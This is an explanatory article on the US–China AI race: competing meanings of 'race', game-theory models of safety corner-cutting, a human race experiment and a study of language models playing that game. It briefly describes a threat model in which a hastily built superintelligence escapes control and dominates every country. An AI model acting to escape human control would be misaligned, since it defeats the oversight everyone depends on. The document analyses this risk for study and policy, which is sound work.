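# The US–China AI arms race: the evidence that rivalry makes AI less safe, and what summits and talks have changed

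## The claim that the United States and China are in an AI arms race

The US–China AI arms race is a common name for the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence. Most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are based in one of the two countries. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, and in July 2025 the Trump administration titled its national AI plan *Winning the Race*.

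In an AI arms race, each state speeds up AI development mainly because it fears the other will get ahead. Two countries are not in an arms race if each would develop AI at the same speed without the other. Many people who work on AI safety think that the United States and China are in such a race, or close to one, and that it pushes developers to take fewer precautions than either country would choose alone. Several China specialists doubt that the race exists. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the word "race" for three different competitions.

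### Three competitions under one name

Safety researchers worry most about the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Being first might matter more here than with most technologies, because an AI system good enough to do AI research could help build a better one, which could do the research better still. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the mere possibility of world dominance for the winner could set off an arms race.

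Armed forces compete over AI too, but mostly over tools that do not require AGI, such as software that picks out targets in drone footage, steers vehicles or advises commanders. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American technology companies still spend hundreds of times as much on data centres.

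The remaining competition is to spread AI through the economy, into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. It has no finish line, and a country that comes second still gets most of the benefit. On this view the nearest precedent is 5G, the mobile network standard. David Edelman, a former adviser to President Obama, recalls in the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the United States built its 5G networks and still ended up depending on foreign hardware. On the same episode Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously and want it everywhere, but AGI is not their overriding goal. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee the same thing in April. Both statements are one analyst's judgement about policymakers, and he allows that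 some founders of Chinese AI companies do talk about AGI.

People who mix up the three competitions draw bad inferences. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reviews the China-related reasons Americans give for not slowing down, and several have little to do with frontier models. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and memory, and spare electricity would not give them either during a pause in American development. The electricity advantage may well help China run AI cheaply across its economy, but it is weak evidence about who will reach AGI first.

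Official terms have added to the confusion. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports Trump's explanation that "artificial" means fake. So when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a dialogue with China on SI, he meant AI of every kind. But Sputnik's report of his speech, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), expands SI as "superintelligence", which is a much narrower subject.

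### The argument as a chain of five links

The claim that rivalry makes AI less safe, and that diplomacy could help, is really five claims:

1. Each side believes that it is racing the other.
2. That belief speeds up development.
3. Speed reduces precautions.
4. Fewer precautions raise the risk of an accident, a war or the loss of human control over AI.
5. Neither side can slow down alone, but both could do so by agreement.

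A five-step argument like this is easier to believe than it should be, because each step sounds plausible. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The steps are surely not independent, and nobody knows the right numbers, but each step still needs its own kind of evidence.

Public statements, laws and budgets are evidence of what each side believes, but they are hard to interpret, because a politician who wants fewer regulations or more power stations has reason to talk about a race whatever he believes. Edelman told Brookings that race talk in the United States looks more like a justification after the fact, while in China the idea of a race is more deeply held. Rendall and colleagues come close to the opposite view, writing that China is not obviously talking or behaving,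 at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Even if only the Americans believe in the race, their developers may still build AI just as hastily as if both countries did. But the remedy would be different, because the United States could slow down without anyone's agreement if China were not trying to overtake it.

Money spent, chips bought, and the months between models show how fast AI development is moving, but not whether belief in a race is speeding it up. Nobody can observe how fast American companies would move without China, and they also compete with each other, in what Chan describes as a race among the American laboratories. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that belief in a race speeds up development, unless the pace changes when something changes in the other country, such as the release of a strong model or a new chip rule.

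The evidence on whether speed leads to fewer precautions comes from formal models of when cutting corners is advantageous, experiments in which people simulate a race, and the conduct of real companies, whose published safety rules can become looser or stricter under competition. Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could make AI less safe but do not measure the effect. They argue that AGI is quicker to build without regard for safety, and that a race shortens the time left to solve the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend), draws money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems.

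The claim that fewer precautions lead to disaster has the most varied evidence and the least direct. Evidence on the risk of war comes from histories of earlier arms races and from exercises with simulated crises. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes to war: less time to decide in a crisis, the handing of nuclear launch decisions to machines, and a preventive attack by a state that expects to fall behind permanently. They also give reasons for doubt, chiefly that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and would hesitate to bomb each other's data centres. Evidence on loss of control comes from expert opinion and from incidents with current systems. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is evidence that the worry is common in the field, but not that it is correct, since nobody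 has yet observed a superintelligent system.

Game theory, the history of arms control and recent diplomacy help show whether the United States and China are stuck without an agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a powerful supporter of the idea that they are. In an essay that Qian quotes, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China; if they slowed down more, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

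### Why cautious rivals might still rush

People who defend this chain use three concepts. The first is a race to the bottom on safety, in which each competitor cuts precautions because the others might, leaving all of them worse off. For example, two delivery firms might compete by promising ever shorter waiting times. One stops inspecting its vans to save an hour, and the other follows so as not to lose customers. Both end up with the same share of the market as before and more accidents. Within a country, a regulator can require every firm to carry out inspections, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

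A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built missile defences around Moscow. American planners saw these as a threat to their ability to retaliate and developed missiles that carried several warheads each, which left the Soviet Union less safe than before. This could happen without either side wanting an attack. American chip restrictions can work in a similar way. Their supporters regard them as protection, but the Chinese government, which objected to the latest set in November 2026, can read them as an attempt to hold China down.

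A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The closest any country has come in modern history was the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but American leaders could not use it to dictate Soviet policy, and the Soviet Union soon had its own bomb. Analysts disagree about whether superintelligence would confer a greater advantage. Some cited by Rendall and colleagues think it could find an enemy's submarines and missile launchers and so cancel nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erode any lead. Even while this is unresolved, a government may act out of fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better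 dead than Red" and suggest that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

How bad the situation is for diplomacy depends on which of two simple games the rivals are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners pays whatever the other side does. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet. In a stag hunt, caution pays if the other side is cautious too. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will settle for a hare that he can catch alone. The payoffs to one state might look like this, with 4 the best result and 1 the worst:

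| Game and choice | Other side careful | Other side hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: careful | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hasty | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: careful | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: hasty | 3 | 2 |

The games' payoffs differ only in the column where the other side is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side does best by rushing while its rival is careful, and in the stag hunt, it does best when both are careful. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is careful, and treat the payoffs as amounts. In the stag hunt, being careful yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and rushing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing yields one point more on average at every value of *p*.

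Diplomats need to know which game the two countries are playing. In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough. Regular talks, shared safety research or a hotline might raise *p* past the threshold, after which each side keeps its word out of self-interest. These measures don't work in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that fully trusts its rival has as much reason to cheat as one that doesn't. An agreement then needs verification, a way to check that each side complies, and some penalty for cheating.

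Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what winning would bring. If the winner of a hasty race would get a decisive strategic advantage, each country has a reason to overtake a careful rival, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If a hastily built superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control, a country would gain nothing by winning through haste, and the race is closer to a stag hunt. Governments act on their own estimates of these outcomes, so one that wrongly thinks control is easy will act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

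### The main camps

Some, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that the United States should keep a large lead over China, because a lead protects it and gives it time to work on safety. Others argue that both countries should slow down together, or at least cooperate on safety, because nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. A third camp holds that there is no such race, because the two countries want different things from AI. In this view, talk of a race mainly serves to rule out cooperation and regulation, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues.

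Amodei does not fit this division, because he wants to slow frontier AI development and also wants the lead over China to be as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough to permit a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer, which is a problem for a policy of getting ahead first and slowing down later. Sceptics point out that companies have profited from the race story, though this does not make the story false. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, two suppliers of military software, urged a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China and each won lucrative contracts. The story could also become true. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing now, think it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that it already has.

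### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- 7 October 2022: The US government restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park; China attends.
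- 15 November 2023: Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold those talks in Geneva.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and Britain host the second summit, in Seoul.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- November 2024: A US congressional commission recommends a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.
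- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration publishes *Winning the Race*.
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi agree on a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China under conditions.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
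- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier".
- 26 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announce a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, as CBS News reports.
- 11 November 2026: Sputnik reports Bessent's announcement that the dialogue has begun.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
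- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- December 2026: The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

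## What game theory says about rivalry and safety

Formal models can show what follows if the United States and China are racing, and when a competitor who would rather be careful will cut precautions anyway. They cannot show that the two countries are racing. The main models' results differ on several practical questions, such as whether rivals should know more about each other and whether regulation helps. Most of the models describe companies, so applying them to governments requires a further inference.

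### A leader with a rival close behind

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

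A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the follower undercuts only if

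*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader that is more careful than *D*/*e* will lose the race, and one that is less careful takes risks for nothing. It therefore chooses *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*), which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. For example:

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
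| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | None |

Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. People who want the United States to stay far ahead and people who want better relations with China can both appeal to this model. But a single policy may change both numbers. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 62.5%. Nobody can put a lead measured in months into the formula, because *D* stands for the amount of precaution a leader can take without losing.

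Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when luck decides who is ahead. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than recklessness. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
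| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, this happens because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

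More surprisingly, ignorance is safest in this model, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But more information does not always increase the risk. With two teams and both µ and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 78% when teams know only their own capability to 67% when they know everyone's.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, that each team chooses only once, and that a team that loses the race cannot cause a disaster. It leaves out enmity above 1, so it does not cover officials who would prefer a disaster to the other side winning.

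### When regulation helps and when it hurts

Real competitors can change course many times and copy each other. *To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race over many rounds. In each round, a team either takes precautions or skips them. Skipping them makes the team *v* times as fast but gives it a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams copy whichever behaviour is more successful.

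In a short race the final prize outweighs anything earned on the way. Two careful teams then get half the prize each. A careful team gets nothing against a hasty one. A hasty team gets (1 − *p*)*v* against a careful team and half of that against another hasty team, because speed brings the prize sooner. From these payoffs it follows that:

- two careful teams do better than two hasty ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*;
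- in an even mixture of both kinds, careful teams do better on average only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when the risk lies between them, because all the teams would be better off being careful, but the habit of skipping precautions still spreads. Above 78%, teams become careful without regulation. Below 33%, even the group as a whole does better when teams skip precautions, so a rule that forces everyone to be careful does harm.

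Han and colleagues found that in a long race, under some conditions, a regulator should encourage risk-taking, because teams would otherwise be more cautious than is good for their own payoffs. Once harm to bystanders is counted too, regulation helps at lower levels of risk. Including that harm is more sensible for a technology that might kill people who never chose to build it.

### Slowing down under a shared danger

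The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two self-interested firms would slow down without any regulator. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from zero to a maximum speed of one. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than one. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

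The simplest case is a constant risk λ per unit of time whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and the price is the added risk λ. A firm that slows down while its rival races on gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. There are three possible outcomes:

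| Risk λ | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Both race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Both can slow down, and racing forever is no longer stable |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these values, the firms are in something close to a stag hunt, and neither gains by being the first to hold back if the other will race regardless. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that pauses while its rival catches up earns 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it keeps racing.

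Cooperation is therefore easier when the danger is greater. Faster safety research also helps, though a race is still possible. But the firms must start cooperating before capability gets too far ahead of safety. After that, the leader keeps racing even under the cooperative strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by a delay *L*, during which a firm that abandons a slowdown can build up a hidden lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the risk is low, a slowdown fails whatever the delay. At intermediate levels of risk it can survive short delays, and when the risk is high enough it can survive any delay. With the same values as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.6, the longest delay it can survive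 is about 0.09 units of time. At a risk of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61. The units are abstract, but the limit is about seven times as long at the higher risk, so rivals need much less inspection when both have a lot to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes a race safer, but their models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms see what their rivals are doing and can retaliate against cheating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) got a similar result in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot start again. In that model, the later firms learn of a rival's decision, the further the technology goes. Arrangements that let each country see whether the other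 is keeping its word should therefore do more good than better intelligence on how far ahead the other is, though in practice one inspection might reveal both.

### More competitors and larger prizes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

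In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. They make AGI more dangerous if there are many firms, but safer if there are few, because AGI is then worth having and the firms spend part of the money on protecting it. If the same were true of countries, two might be few enough that cutting a competitor's computing power would make its AI less safe. The model was not built to assess export controls, but it gives a reason not to assume that fewer chips always mean less danger.

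The authors are also more hopeful about acting alone than the simple prisoner's dilemma suggests, because if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of AI companies' haste comes from the prize for winning. In his scenario, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Gan defines a company's "hurdle" as how much another month of delay must reduce the total danger for the company to accept it.

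Under a common rule for all three companies, the hurdle equals the monthly discount rate *r*, which he sets at 0.25%. A racing company has a higher hurdle for two reasons. It bears only a third of the losses that its own haste causes, which triples the hurdle to 0.75%. A delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize. For *N* companies the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing company's hurdle is about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The consequences are large:

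| What influences the three companies | Compute spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for speed, and each bears a third of the losses it causes | 50% | 75% |
| Prize for speed, but each bears all the losses it causes | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and each bears a third of the losses it causes | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but removing it after the companies bear their full losses closes only 39%. The figures differ because the two causes of the gap, the prize and the losses the companies don't bear, multiply each other. The average of the two percentages is 65%, or 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

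These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of the AI industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to make that true. The prize therefore accounts, by construction, for whatever the other causes cannot explain. The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety research keeps making progress in the extra months. If it made none, slowing down would only lengthen the dangerous period, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

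Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026. The Accord is a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race in place. If the audits led every company to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, the companies would also raise their capability spending from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule, it would fall to 4%. A 21-point drop would still be well worth having, so the calculation supports adding a speed limit to the Accord rather than abandoning it.

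A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three adopts the rule's pace, the other two cut their spending on capability only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow the companies as much as a common rule, since nobody could get ahead. But the discoveries would also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out, so publishing does little for a race between countries unless both do it.

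### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. A government has more reason than a company to count the deaths of its own citizens. But unlike a company, it may also fear conquest, which could make slowing down harder.

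A few models do have the US and China as players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, started from a single prisoner's dilemma. In that game, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both sabotage. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the same game for the choice between hurrying towards AGI and managing its risks together. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* rejects that description. The disagreement is about the payoffs, because anyone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that a country does better by racing when its rival is careful.

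Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that a shared catastrophe may not deter the two countries. Suppose leading is worth *W*, following is worth *F*, and the expected loss from catastrophe is *C* whichever country leads. Each country then compares *W* − *C* with *F* − *C*. Because *C* cancels out, each races if *W* is greater than *F*, however terrible the catastrophe. This holds only if a country cannot reduce the danger by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses makes both sides safer, so the danger does not cancel out. Tan's assumption is more plausible for a country that is behind, or for one of many competitors, than for a clear leader.

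### Three dangers and the case for racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that even a country that cares only about itself should not race to AGI, because it might be overtaken, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. A race has at most one winner, and it might not be the United States.

They also argue that rivals would find it harder to compare their strength than in older arms races, which could lead to war. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't count AI in the same way, and tests of its abilities are unreliable. Two governments might therefore each believe that they would win. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, since a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems. The authors concede that AI could also prevent wars, by helping to monitor arms control agreements and by reducing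 misjudgement.

A country with superintelligence might be able to dominate the others. The last danger, which has no precedent, is that the superintelligence might escape control and dominate every country, including the one that built it.

*Against Racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is riskier than its supporters think, that winning would bring less than they expect, and that cooperation is a realistic alternative. The paper uses a decision matrix to show how much the choice to race depends on the first two claims.

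In this example, which uses invented numbers, victory is worth 1 to a country, a disaster 0, and a balanced outcome in which both were careful 0.8. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. In the low-risk case, the chance of disaster is 2% if neither country races, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. In the high-risk case, these chances are 10%, 40% and 60%.

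| Assumptions | Both careful | Race against a careful rival | Careful against a racing rival | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, rival's victory worth 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.48 | Race |
| High risk, rival's victory worth 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.24 | Do as the rival does |
| High risk, rival's victory worth 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.32 | Be careful |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle row is a stag hunt. In the bottom row, being careful is better whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion is strongest in that case.

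The best argument for racing is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, a rival's victory could mean permanent subjection and might be worth 0.2 or less. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. The arithmetic partly supports him. At a value of 0.2, a country whose rival is already racing should race too, unless doing so would cut the chance of avoiding disaster by more than two-thirds. At 0.6, that threshold falls to a quarter.

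The value of coming second therefore matters a great deal, and nobody knows what it is. Fearon, in an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that the winner could dominate a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues report his argument about countermeasures and his point that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. That gives the other side time to copy the invention or counter it. An AI that could speed up manufacturing as well as research would weaken this objection, but it would still need factories, materials and time.

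Supporters of racing also face a problem that better evidence on military technology would not solve. A more powerful superintelligence would be more valuable to the country that controlled it, but also harder to control. An AI able to overcome China's heavily protected nuclear forces could probably overcome the precautions of a company that built it in a hurry. Supporters are therefore inconsistent if they assume an overwhelming advantage for the winner but keep the risk of disaster as low as in the top row of the table, unless they have a separate reason to expect low risk, such as a belief that the alignment problem is easy. The case for racing then depends on that belief as much as on China.

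The better choice also depends on what China is doing. In both high-risk rows, racing against a careful rival is worth 0.60, while being careful too is worth 0.72. An American government that thought the risk was high would therefore need good evidence that China was racing before it had a reason to race.

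## Race experiments and crisis exercises

Game theorists work out what players would do if they followed their incentives exactly. To find out what people really do, some researchers pay volunteers to play a simplified race, and others ask officials and experts to act out an invented crisis. Volunteers' choices are easy to count, but the volunteers stand to lose only a few pounds. Officials know how governments work, but they play few games and produce mostly discussion, which is hard to turn into numbers.

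### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race model much like Han's earlier one into an online game. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. The players averaged 28 years old, and 44% were South African.

Each player played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Safe also earned 1.4 points less per round than Unsafe, whatever the opponent did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

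The danger in choosing Unsafe was a "setback", which wiped out everything the winner had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers ran no risk. For a race of nine rounds, the rules give these average earnings per player, in points:

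| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe choice against an opponent who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But the game's prize rule makes caution hard to sustain, because a single Unsafe choice against a careful opponent wins the whole prize at little risk. The real race is like this only if a tiny lead in AI would be worth nearly everything, and that claim, about decisive strategic advantage, is disputed.

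Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. Players facing a maximum risk of 10% chose it 64% of the time, but this modest difference may have a cause other than risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

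The paper's title refers to findings that came from a later search for patterns in the data. Such findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because people who look for enough patterns will usually find one.

There is better evidence that players tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. At those odds, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. But when Fernández Domingos and Han ran the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the factor fell to 1.3 and was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The lower figure may be an underestimate, because two players influence each other from the start and a shared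 baseline can hide some of that influence.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of the lead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play, which is hard to interpret because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal, so "drives" in the title is too strong.

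More fundamentally, the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival and no comparison group developed the same technology alone. Some of it may have come from the low stakes, since a setback cost a player a couple of pounds and harmed nobody else. Unlike governments, the players also couldn't talk to each other, make promises or agree on inspections, which probably made cooperation harder than it would be between two states.

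### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played this game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the paper's authors, so it is not an independent check on their experiment. The main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them small, cheap versions. Pham and colleagues also gave some models a sentence about how much risk their company's executive liked to take, at six levels from very cautious to very bold. Results for six of the seven models were:

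| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Rise in Unsafe choices from most cautious to boldest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 51 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 61 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 98 points |
| People | 56% | Not applicable |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 63 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Not tested |

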